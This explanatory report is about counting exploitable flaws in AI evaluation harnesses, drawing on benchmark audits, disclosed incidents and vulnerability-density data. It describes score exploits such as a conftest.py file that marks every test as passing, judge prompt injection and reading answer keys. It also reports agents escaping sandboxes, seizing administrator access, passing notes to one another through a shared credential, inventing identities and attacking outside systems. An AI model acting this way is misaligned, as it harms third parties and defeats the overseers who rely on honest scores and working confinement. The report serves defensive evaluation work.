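# Estimating how many exploitable flaws an AI evaluation harness contains

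## What an evaluation harness is and what counts as a flaw in it

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Many evaluations now test agents, models that work through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an evaluation harness as the infrastructure that runs evaluations from end to end, supplying instructions and tools and recording every step. A harness for agents also needs a sandbox, which limits what the agent can read, change and reach, and a grader, which checks whether the agent completed the task and assigns the score.

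Harnesses contain errors, as other software does. An agent can exploit some of them to get credit for work it has not done, so that its score misstates its ability. It can exploit others to reach machines that the operators meant to keep off limits. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI left their sandbox and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Anyone who relies on a score or a sandbox therefore has a reason to ask how many such errors remain in the harness. Answering that question requires defining what the harness includes and what counts as one error.

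### One run from prompt to score

In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks), the agent receives a bug report from a real software project and has to write a patch, a code change that fixes the bug. For each task, the orchestrating code reads the task file, starts a sandbox and sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with a command, and the orchestrating code passes it into the sandbox and returns the output. This repeats until the agent stops or runs out of time. The agent chooses the text of every reply, and a program outside the sandbox has to interpret it. Security engineers call this a trust boundary, a point where something the agent controls meets something that the score or the confinement depends on. If the orchestrating code mistakenly executes part of a reply itself, the agent is running commands outside the sandbox.

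The sandbox is often a container, a closed-off group of processes with its own file system. Containers usually share the core of the operating system, the kernel, with the host machine. The trust boundary runs through the kernel, the program that starts containers, and the configuration files that set their permissions. Each tool the agent has inside the container passes its requests to another program, which has to handle them safely. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a research environment in which each run had its own container with a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, while separate controls governed the network.

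Package installation shows why this matters. Coding tasks often need packages from the internet, and OpenAI did not want containers to contact public package sites directly. It had them use a package proxy instead, which served an internal copy of the packages through a product called Artifactory. Such a proxy takes requests from the agent and may also be connected to the internet, in which case an agent that gains control of the proxy gains that connection too. The proxy also required a login, and many of OpenAI's workloads used the same stored credential for it. The trust boundary at a credential depends on its permissions, and the danger is anything the login allows beyond what the task needs.

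The harness must also store the reference answers somewhere. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional benchmark called BrokenBench as a running example, and BrokenBench keeps the answers on the host machine, outside the container. Some real harnesses leave them in the sandbox's file system or at a public web address, where the agent can read them if it chooses to.

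The last component is the grader, which may run a test suite, compare strings, inspect a database or use another language model to judge the result. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the transcript relies on the agent's own account. Checking the outcome is better, though the agent may have been able to alter the database as well. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated benchmark auditor that starts by mapping every place where the grading code interacts with data the agent controls.

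### From defects to exploitable flaws

A defect is any error in code, design or configuration that makes software behave other than intended. Most defects, such as a misspelled log message, are no use to an attacker. A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone break a security rule of the system. The standard reference is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public system for numbering vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability must allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and behaviour without a security impact should not count as one. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. The attack surface is every point at which an agent's actions or output can affect the harness. Abdelnabi and colleagues include in it the container software, configuration files, orchestrating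 code and scoring.

An exploitable flaw is a vulnerability, design error or misconfiguration that a given agent could find and use within a given budget. The same harness can therefore have two exploitable flaws for a weak agent and twenty for a strong one. The earlier terms don't quite fit here because a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone can use it, and a grader that accepts a wrong answer may break no security rule.

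Exploitable flaws do two kinds of damage. A scoring flaw lets an agent get credit without doing the task, and SWE-bench has a simple example. The harness applies the agent's patch in a container and runs the project's tests in the same container. Before running them, it restores the test files on its list but leaves any new files the agent has added. PyTest, which runs the tests, automatically loads any file named conftest.py at the top of the project. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line conftest.py that changes every test result to a pass, which earns credit on almost all of the tasks without fixing any bugs.

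A containment flaw lets an agent reach something outside its sandbox. In one BrokenBench scenario, the container has access to the interface that manages containers on the host. The agent uses it to start a new container with full privileges and reads the host's files from there. Those files include the answers, so the agent also gets a perfect score. A count should still list this flaw once, with both the escape and the false score noted as effects. Moving the answers to another machine would prevent the false score but not the escape.

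### Hard cases

The flaws in a harness include insecure settings as well as coding errors, because the operator's settings are part of what confines the agent. If the operator leaves an outbound network route open, that route is as useful to the agent as a coding error with the same effect, even if every program in the sandbox works as its programmers intended. The CVE Program tells its numbering authorities to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but generally not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to those defaults. That exclusion is reasonable for a supplier, who cannot answer for what customers do with a product, but it is wrong for a harness because it would leave out the operator's own mistakes.

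Whether the route is a flaw depends on the rule for that evaluation. OpenAI meant some workloads to run without internet access and gave others limited browsing or package installation. An open route breaks the rule for workloads meant to run offline but may be harmless for those allowed some access.

Design errors can be just as hard to see in the code. OpenAI gave its agents the shared Artifactory credential so that they could fetch packages. In May 2026, agents in separate runs began using it to leave notes for one another in Artifactory, and the notes grew into a message board. According to OpenAI, they did this without exploiting a vulnerability. A survey of coding errors would have found none in this part of the system, but the design belongs in the count as a containment flaw because it let agents in supposedly isolated containers communicate.

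Some faults matter only in combination. Wang and colleagues point out that internet access may not help an agent if no useful information is online. An answer key on a public web page is also harmless if the harness's sandbox has no network access. If both conditions are present, the agent can download the answers. An auditor who asked only whether an agent could use each condition on its own would dismiss both.

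Flaws are also hard to count when cheating requires a combination of conditions. A harness might have three open network routes and four public copies of the answer key, where any route can reach any copy. It would be defensible to count seven flaws (the unwanted conditions), twelve (the working ways to cheat) or three (the routes an engineer could close to stop all the cheating).

### Why the number depends on a counting rule

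People who catalogue software vulnerabilities have argued for two decades about how to count them. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), an early draft from the organisation that maintained the CVE list, gives the example of an invented program with five bugs. Three are buffer overflows, in which input exceeds its allotted memory, and two are SQL injections, in which input inserts database commands. The bugs affect two versions of the program and three of its input parameters. The number of vulnerabilities an analyst counts depends on how they group the bugs.

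| Grouping rule | Identifiers for the same five bugs |
|---|---|
| One per public report | 1 |
| One per type of bug | 2 |
| One per affected version | 2 |
| One per input parameter | 3 |
| One per type and version (MITRE's choice in 2005) | 4 |
| One per bug | 5 |

A practical weakness of grouping by type was that security researchers did not agree on the types. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a paper for the US Department of Homeland Security, proposed asking instead whether an engineer could fix one bug independently of the others. A 2018 version of MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* adopted that test and made clear that separate fixes need only be possible, so ten bugs that a vendor fixes in a single update still count as ten if each could have been fixed separately.

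Under the current rules, in force since August 2026, numbering authorities should still give separate identifiers to vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently, and a single identifier when they are unsure. If several conditions cause a vulnerability only in combination, they count as one vulnerability, so the open network and the public answer key would probably share an identifier.

The CVE system is a poor source of totals for harnesses, even if its test is useful. The CVE Program advises against identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so a laboratory's in-house harness could have many flaws and no CVE entries of its own. The test also works best on errors that a patch can remove. When Wang and colleagues patched benchmarks in which the agent and the grader shared an environment, the original exploits stopped working, but on several of them a second audit soon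 found new ones. They concluded that such flaws are "design choices to be undone". Counting the design choice gives a total of one for such a benchmark, while a count of exploits would grow for as long as anyone kept looking.

### A program with infinitely many vulnerabilities

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) present a 622-line C program, the Vulnerability Factory, and prove that it yields infinitely many distinct vulnerabilities. The program starts with eleven functions, each containing one classic vulnerability. Every time it runs, it reads a counter n, writes a new module with five more vulnerabilities, compiles the module as a separate library and adds one to the counter. The details of the vulnerabilities vary with n. For example, one buffer in module n holds 16 + n bytes, so an exploit for module 7 needs changes to work on module 42.

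After k runs, the total is 11 + 5k vulnerabilities. This exceeds any limit C once k is greater than (C − 11)/5, so the total has no finite bound. The proof also needs the vulnerabilities to be distinct. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos rely on the CVE system for this, since each module is a separate component and an engineer could fix one without touching the rest. Rejecting one of the five templates would change little, because the other four still add 4k vulnerabilities.

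Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the objection that, because the program exists to produce vulnerabilities, we can learn nothing from it about those that programmers create by accident. They reply that their proof concerns the existence of vulnerabilities, not their causes, and that the size of a set does not depend on where its members came from. They add that the CVE system does not distinguish deliberate vulnerabilities from accidental ones.

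The reply is right about the mathematics but wrong about CVE. The CVE Program forbids identifiers for vulnerabilities deliberately implemented for education or research, and its *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, in force when the paper appeared, contained the same prohibition. The source code of the program in question describes it as a teaching tool, so its official count is zero. The count by type of weakness is eleven, because the five templates repeat types already among the original functions. Counting each faulty piece of the original source once gives sixteen, and only a count by generated module gives infinity.

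So the proof is best read as a result about counting rules. It does not show that a typical harness has an endless supply of flaws, and Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say that it may be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a well-engineered program. Studies of flaw lifetimes offer evidence on whether the supply runs out in practice. Evaluations raise a similar counting problem because agents write code too. In another BrokenBench scenario, the agent writes a testing program that contains a buffer overflow, the program crashes, and the grader, which checks only for a crash, awards credit for a discovery. An agent could write any number of such programs, but the harness would still have only one flaw, a grader that does not check whose code crashed.

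### The quantity to estimate

A useful estimate has to leave out vulnerabilities that no agent would ever exploit. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite estimates that attackers have used about 6% or fewer of published vulnerabilities, and a RAND study that put the median time to develop a working exploit at 22 days. Those figures describe attacks on ordinary software, mostly by people, and may be a poor guide to what an agent can do in a harness, but they show why the definition of a flaw should account for the effort needed to exploit it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest, as a rough proxy rather than a guarantee, treating an environment as effectively secure if an agent told to cheat has not compromised it after spending a set sum, such as $10,000.

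A budget also keeps the number finite, since an agent with limited money and time can take only a limited number of actions. The estimate should specify the agent as exactly as the budget, including its model, tools and instructions. Agents also vary from run to run, so "could find" has to mean success in a stated share of repeated attempts. The CVE test, which counts flaws separately if they can be fixed independently, works well enough for deciding which flaws are distinct, with two additions. A chain of conditions that work only together counts as one flaw, and so does a design error, however many exploits it allows. The quantity to estimate is then the number of distinct flaws in one version of a harness, with its actual settings, that a stated agent could find and use within a stated budget.

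## What audits and incidents have found in real harnesses

Evidence about flaws in real harnesses comes mainly from researchers who audit public benchmarks for scoring flaws and from organisations that have disclosed containment failures in their own evaluations. Their findings show what kinds of flaws exist and where in the harness they occur, but neither group tried to count the flaws that a stated agent could exploit within a stated budget.

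### Ten benchmarks under audit

The most direct count of scoring flaws comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran BenchJack on ten agent benchmarks and published the results in May 2026. They chose benchmarks that leading developers regularly use and some of the newest coding benchmarks. The ten benchmarks contain 8,614 tasks in total. The smallest, FrontierSWE, has 17 very hard programming projects, and the largest, NetArena, has 5,030 network management tasks.

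BenchJack runs a coding agent, in this case Anthropic's Claude Code, through three stages. During reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code, works out how it runs and scores tasks, and lists every task. During the flaw scan, it looks for eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional analysis tools that search code for dangerous patterns. It records each finding with the file and line, the tasks affected and one of four severity levels. Finally, it writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks, and repeatedly revises it to cover more of them.

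In the third stage, the exploit must stay close to an ordinary run. It has to start the benchmark in the official way, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information a model could see and actions it could take during a real evaluation. If an auditor edited the benchmark's files beforehand, the exploit would not show what an agent could do.

Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from past cases of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task.

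| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's patch and the tests in one container |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public code repository holds 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text that the agent wrote | AgentBench's database grader treats some answers as program code |
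| Judge prompt injection | The agent's answer can give instructions to the model that grades it | WebArena pastes the answer straight into the judge's prompt |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right string | One long list of common answers passes many WebArena tasks |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task | MLE-bench does not treat an error in its grader as a failed task |
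| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a result that the agent could have altered | FrontierSWE takes the score from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | AgentBench's database container can control other containers on its host |

BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks, and on nine of them the exploit reached a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes very different kinds of task, the exploit got credit for every database task but scored below 90% overall. Isolation failures contributed to the main exploit on four benchmarks, and trust in untrusted output also contributed on four, including two (SWE-bench Pro and FrontierSWE) where both contributed.

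In all, BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, but its classes overlap, so the count may include duplicates. Wang and colleagues list the conftest.py flaw in SWE-bench Verified under untrusted output in their summary of the benchmarks, and later use it as their example of an isolation failure. Both labels are reasonable. Stopping the agent's file from loading would remove the flaw under either label, so it counts as one flaw under the independent-fix test, but a ledger organised by class could easily list it twice.

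The total also includes findings that no exploit has confirmed. The audit produced ten working exploits, one for each benchmark, and each proves that the flaws it uses are real. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some findings only widen the attack surface, and that whether an agent can exploit weak string matching or a gap in the evaluation logic may depend on the task and the grading model. They found code execution in the grader to be the most severe class of flaw, and prompt injection and weak string matching to be among the mildest. So 219 is probably too high as a count of the exploitable flaws among BenchJack's findings, and it doesn't include any flaws that BenchJack missed.

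### Why 22 flaws per benchmark says little about risk

Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or every task in the benchmark. This is because the tasks share the code that starts the container, runs the agent and scores the result, so an error there affects all of them. Each task also has its own files, such as a description, a reference answer and perhaps some tests, and an error in those affects only that task. For a flaw to affect several tasks but not all, it has to be in code that only some tasks use, like AgentBench's database grader.

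The average is about 22 flaws per benchmark, but the risk to a score depends on how many tasks the flaws cover between them. The highest possible hack rate is the share of tasks on which at least one flaw gives credit. In a benchmark with 812 tasks, the size of WebArena, forty flaws that each affect a different task allow a hack rate of 40/812, or 4.9%, while one flaw in the shared grader allows 100%.

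Flaws in shared code also take less effort per task to exploit, because an agent that finds one can use the same exploit everywhere, whereas forty separate flaws may need forty separate discoveries. Wang and colleagues observed that isolation failures were fewer but worked across whole benchmarks, while code-execution flaws and logic gaps were common but often needed case-by-case work even after the agent had found the basic technique. An agent with a limited budget might never exploit most of the flaws that need such work.

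Single-task flaws matter more once the maintainers have fixed the shared code, because they then determine the hack rate. A useful audit would therefore count flaws in shared code and flaws in individual tasks separately for each benchmark, and report the share of tasks affected by the single-task flaws.

### Tasks that are wrong without being exploitable

Other audits have produced larger numbers, mostly by counting a different kind of problem. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the BenchJack team, describe Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), a tool that checks individual tasks for faults in the instructions, environment and evaluation. Across 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, it flagged major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

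Wang, Bianchi and colleagues define a major issue as one that makes a task unsolvable. For example, the instructions might contradict each other, or the container might lack a program that the prompt requires. An agent gains nothing from such a fault. When the researchers removed the tasks with issues, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On balance, the faults had lowered scores, unlike scoring flaws, which raise them.

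ABA's evaluation category includes some scoring flaws, namely tests that accept plainly wrong output. But it also includes tests that reject valid solutions and reference answers that are incorrect, so 25.7% should not be read as a hack rate. A low figure doesn't make a benchmark safe either, because even when the tasks are sound, an agent can exploit a grader that accepts whatever the agent's container reports. ABA found major issues in 14.1% of coding tasks, one of the lowest rates of any field, yet BenchJack's exploits got credit on nearly every task in the coding benchmarks it audited.

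OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. A flawed test may accept wrong patches or reject correct ones, and only the first kind of flaw helps an agent cheat. The percentage shows that scores on those problems are unreliable, but it is not the share of problems that an agent could exploit.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) helps distinguish these problems by separating task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that a task tests the ability in question, and outcome validity means that the score reflects success at the task. Wang and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues inspected benchmarks by hand and found performance overestimated by up to 100%. Most scoring flaws are failures of outcome validity that favour the agent. An answer key within the agent's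 reach is also a failure of task validity, because the agent can succeed without the ability the task is meant to test.

ABA is more useful here as evidence of how reliable automated auditors are. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes to a batch of tasks, and Wang, Bianchi and colleagues divided these fixes into 21 issues. ABA found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged tasks that the maintainers had not touched. The researchers checked 11 of those findings by hand and judged eight right and a ninth partly right. If BenchJack's scan were about as accurate, some 160 to 180 of its 219 findings would be real, and it would have missed others. This is only a rough estimate, because BenchJack looks for different things and the researchers checked only 11 of ABA's additional findings.

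Agents also exploit scoring flaws without being asked to look for them. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the projects' version histories. In a later case, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, the testing firm Frontier Security ran Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 in a sandbox that blocked most of the web. A list of permitted sites, meant for package maintenance, left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable. The model downloaded the benchmark from there and read the answer key, which counts as one scoring flaw because it took both the open route and the public key.

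### Several vulnerabilities behind one incident at OpenAI

Containment flaws are harder to audit from outside because the sandboxes that matter most are private, so outsiders learn about these flaws largely from incidents. The Hugging Face breach began in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The package proxy, Artifactory, failed mainly because its code had vulnerabilities that OpenAI had not known about.

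OpenAI describes what appear to be four vulnerabilities. By 26 May, agents had used one to make Artifactory contact the internet for them. In late June, agents exploited an error in how Artifactory renewed logins and made themselves administrators. OpenAI took the compromised system offline, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew of and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a separate vulnerability. From 9 July, an agent workload exploited another that let it replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's storage with its own.

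Agents also compromised systems other than Artifactory. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. On 19 July, other agents took over a machine hosting an Artifactory container by adapting a published exploit for a publicly known vulnerability in the machine's Linux kernel.

The incident therefore involved at least five code vulnerabilities, plus the shared credential that let agents leave one another messages. It would count as one failure in a tally of incidents, but as at least six flaws under the independent-fix test. Most were in software that OpenAI had taken from elsewhere, so a search limited to the code a laboratory writes for its own harness would have missed them.

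Agents can also add flaws to a harness while using it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anonymous users could read, and used them to regain administrator access. A count of the flaws made in June would have been out of date by July, even if OpenAI's staff had changed nothing.

### Open networks at Irregular and AISI

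OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of them had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testing company Irregular provided the environments. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

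Network isolation failed because it was misconfigured, so Claude did not need a vulnerability to get out. It then broke into the outside systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

Anthropic revised this account in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which adds a fourth incident, from January 2026. The July search had missed it because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review identified only the same four incidents as serious. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier suggestion that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now attributes the attacks partly to recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. The flaw in the harness is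 the same under either explanation, but how often such a flaw leads to an incident also depends on the agent, since another agent might find the same open network and leave it alone.

Two other developers reported similar problems at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that a misconfiguration there gave its models internet access during tests meant to be offline. One model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. In a statement quoted by The News, Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

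That makes six incidents, four at Anthropic and one each at OpenAI and Meta. They may all come from one flaw. OpenAI writes that Irregular told it of related incidents at other laboratories "from the same testing environment", and ComplexDiscovery reports that an Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta incident to the issue Anthropic had disclosed. If a single change to the environment would have closed the network for everyone, the incidents count as one flaw under the independent-fix test. Anthropic has not said whether the January incident had exactly the same cause as the later ones, so the number of flaws could be a little higher.

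The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a simulated network attack 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win over the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox.

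According to OpenAI, AISI's rule was that the agents could attack only the simulated networks, but AISI did not tell them what they could do on the internet. The sandbox worked as AISI had configured it, but it allowed far more access than downloading tools required, and nothing in the network stopped agents from contacting outside systems for other purposes. This fits BenchJack's class of excessive permissions and should count as one design error. A mistake in some prompts also led agents to believe the task had no solution within its limits. AISI thinks this may have encouraged some of the behaviour, though agents with correct instructions misbehaved too.

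### How long the failures went unnoticed

| Failure | First known use | Operator noticed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, package proxy (July route) | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic, open network at Irregular | January | 23 July | about 6 months |
| AISI, unrestricted internet use | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

These intervals run from the first known use of a flaw, but the flaw may be much older. The figure for Anthropic is based on the assumption that one misconfiguration caused all four incidents. Without the January case, the interval is about three months. The starting dates of the other two incidents at Irregular are unclear. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...*, reported in August that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective.

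One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet around 26 May, almost eight weeks before the alert of 19 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided that they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The response was delayed more because staff didn't understand the warnings than because there were too few of them.

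At AISI, general security monitoring caught the problem when data left through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. Anthropic had no alarm and found its incidents by reading old transcripts. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything either.

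### Selection and missing denominators

These harnesses are not a random sample of those in use. Wang and colleagues chose popular benchmarks with public code. Popularity could bias the result in either direction, because more people have looked for faults in well-known benchmarks, but many of those benchmarks were built before anyone expected agents to attack them. Public code also helps the auditor. BenchJack could read the whole grader while designing its exploits, though the exploits had to work with what a model could see during a run. An agent in a private harness would often have to guess how the grader works.

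Even a random sample of ten would leave a wide margin of error. If a share *p* of all benchmarks were exploitable, the chance that all ten in the sample were exploitable would be *p*¹⁰. That chance falls below 5% only when *p* is under about 0.74, so the result would be compatible with a quarter of benchmarks being sound. It would still rule out exploitable benchmarks being rare.

The incidents are reported even more selectively, because the public learns of them only if somebody finds them and decides to publish. They came to light close together partly because one disclosure led to another. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The cluster is therefore poor evidence that containment got worse in July. At least one failure, Anthropic's January incident, had been in the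 records for months.

The one reported search that found nothing comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models. METR wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. If METR had examined *n* independent runs and was certain to detect every case, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 3/*n*. METR did not state the number of runs, so the limit cannot be calculated. The result is still useful because organisations that find nothing rarely publish.

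The rates differ widely where the number of runs is known. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8%). Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%), a rate about 1,900 times lower. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes, used a particularly hard task and gave every agent internet access. Its runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents picked up. The number of runs behind the OpenAI and Meta incidents is unknown.

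Even a full record of runs would give the rate of incidents rather than the number of flaws. An open network causes no incident if no agent uses it, and one misconfiguration at Irregular may have caused six. To estimate flaws per harness, researchers would need to know how many harnesses people had searched, how thoroughly they had searched them, and in how many they had found no flaws.

Counting incidents rather than flaws changes which cause looks most important. Six of the eight containment incidents described here came from a misconfigured network, which suggests that laboratories should check their settings first. But if each separately fixable flaw is counted once, the same eight incidents involved at least five code vulnerabilities, two design errors and perhaps only one misconfiguration. An estimate for a single harness needs the count of flaws, but nearly all of those flaws come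 from OpenAI's unusually detailed account of one environment under attack by very capable agents.

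## Flaws per thousand lines of code

Few laboratories have published anything like OpenAI's account, and most harnesses have never been audited. For an unaudited harness, an analyst can start by multiplying the amount of code by the rate at which people have found vulnerabilities in other software. This takes little effort, but published rates differ by a factor of several hundred, so most of that effort goes into deciding which rates apply.

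### The basic estimate

Defect density is the number of defects in a program divided by its size, usually in thousands of lines of code (KLOC) without comments. Malaiya (2020), in *Quantitative Security*, a set of lecture slides from Colorado State University, gives a typical range from 16 per KLOC down to 0.1, the figure for the Space Shuttle's software. Vulnerability density is the same ratio for vulnerabilities alone. The estimate for a harness is then

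V = L × d × a

where V is the number of vulnerabilities within the agent's reach, L is the size of the code in KLOC, d is the vulnerability density and a is the share of the code that the agent can reach.

L should include third-party code as well as the laboratory's own. According to GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), 80% or more of the code in most applications comes from dependencies, which are packages written by other people. A harness also relies on a kernel and container software, and OpenAI's relied on a package proxy. Most of the vulnerabilities behind the Hugging Face breach were in third-party software.

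Multiplying by *a* assumes that vulnerabilities are spread evenly through the code. This assumption can be tested on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. In 2014, after researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it called Heartbleed, the OpenBSD project and Google each made a copy and removed code they did not need. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, traced 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL at the time but became known only later. OpenBSD removed 22% of the code from its copy, LibreSSL, and with it 25% of the vulnerabilities, about what an even spread predicts. Google removed 70% of the code from its copy, BoringSSL, but only 41% of the vulnerabilities. For an agent that could reach only the 30% Google kept, the formula would have predicted 18 vulnerabilities, but that code contained 35.

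Google kept the code its products use, and researchers probably search such code harder for flaws than they search obsolete ciphers. The harness code an agent can reach is also in constant use, so estimating its flaws from its share of the total lines may give too low a number.

The formula also assumes that vulnerabilities grow in proportion to code. GitHub ran its CodeQL analysis tool on every commit to several thousand popular projects over five years. Potential vulnerabilities rose with the number of lines, and a line written in 2020 was as likely to add one as a line written in 2016. Blessing and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between the amount of code added in four OpenSSL releases and the number of vulnerabilities introduced with it. However, the correlation calculated from their published counts is 0.4, and four releases are too few to be conclusive. GitHub's sample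 is much larger, but it consists of a tool's warnings, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

### Measured densities

Malaiya's slides include a table, taken from a 2006 master's thesis by Woo, that divides each program's known vulnerabilities by its size. The Firefox web browser had 134 in 2.5 million lines, or 0.0536 per thousand lines. The Apache web server had 96, or 0.423 per thousand lines. The Apache row is easy to misread because the size column is headed in millions of lines and a summary above the table gives the density as 0.04. The other numbers in the row fit only if Apache had 227 thousand lines.

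*A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (Wagner, 2016) reports 11 vulnerabilities in the 151,509 lines of source code in version 6.0 of Tomcat, a program that runs Java web applications. That is 0.07 per thousand lines. Tomcat's developers had published 24 vulnerabilities, but Wagner left out the less serious ones, assuming other projects would not count them. Including them raises the rate to 0.16. Keeping to 11 but dividing by all 306,675 lines in the files lowers it to 0.04. The rate for this one program therefore varies by a factor of four, depending on defensible choices about which vulnerabilities and which lines to count.

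Blessing and colleagues instead measured how many CVEs each new release introduced per thousand net lines added. For four OpenSSL releases from 2005 to 2015, the figure ranged from 0.77 to 1.76, which the researchers summarize as about one. Because they subtracted deleted lines from added ones, a release that replaced a lot of old code has a small denominator and a high density. The whole-program method gives a lower figure for OpenSSL, 0.57 per thousand lines, which is the 153 CVEs published from 2010 to 2020 divided by the library's size in April 2014, about 269,000 lines.

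| Software | Vulnerabilities | Lines of code | Per KLOC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 46 | 15 million | 0.0031 | Malaiya |
| Windows XP | 728 | 40 million | 0.0182 | Malaiya |
| Firefox | 134 | 2.5 million | 0.0536 | Malaiya |
| Tomcat 6.0 | 11 | 151,509 | 0.07 | Wagner |
| Wireshark (network analysis) | 292 | 994,607 added | 0.293 | Blessing and colleagues |
| Ubuntu Linux | 1,464 | 3.6 million added | 0.403 | Blessing and colleagues |
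| Apache web server | 96 | 227,000 | 0.423 | Malaiya |
| Mozilla NSS (cryptography) | 16 | 35,554 added | 0.450 | Blessing and colleagues |
| OpenSSL, three releases | 70 | 58,980 added | 1.187 | Blessing and colleagues |

### Vulnerabilities as a share of defects

Malaiya's table also gives the number of known defects in each program. Windows 2000 had 508 known vulnerabilities and 63,000 known defects, a ratio of 0.81%. The table's ratios range from 0.56% for Firefox to 2.32% for Apache. Malaiya quotes earlier guesses of 1% and 5%.

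Vulnerability density is defect density multiplied by this ratio. For Firefox, 9.61 defects per KLOC times 0.557% gives the 0.0536 in the table. The ratio varies about fourfold among these programs while vulnerability density varies more than a hundredfold, so most of the spread comes from differences in the number of recorded defects of all kinds.

A team with a good bug tracker could use the ratio to make an estimate without counting lines. If it had recorded 500 bugs, the range would be about 3 to 12 vulnerabilities. The upper end is probably the better guide for a harness, because the server programs in the table have the highest ratios (1.62% for Windows NT 4.0 server and 2.32% for Apache). Servers mainly handle input from outsiders, much as a harness handles input from its agent. But a harness with few users will have few recorded bugs, whatever its quality, so the estimate will be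 too low.

### Code written by AI

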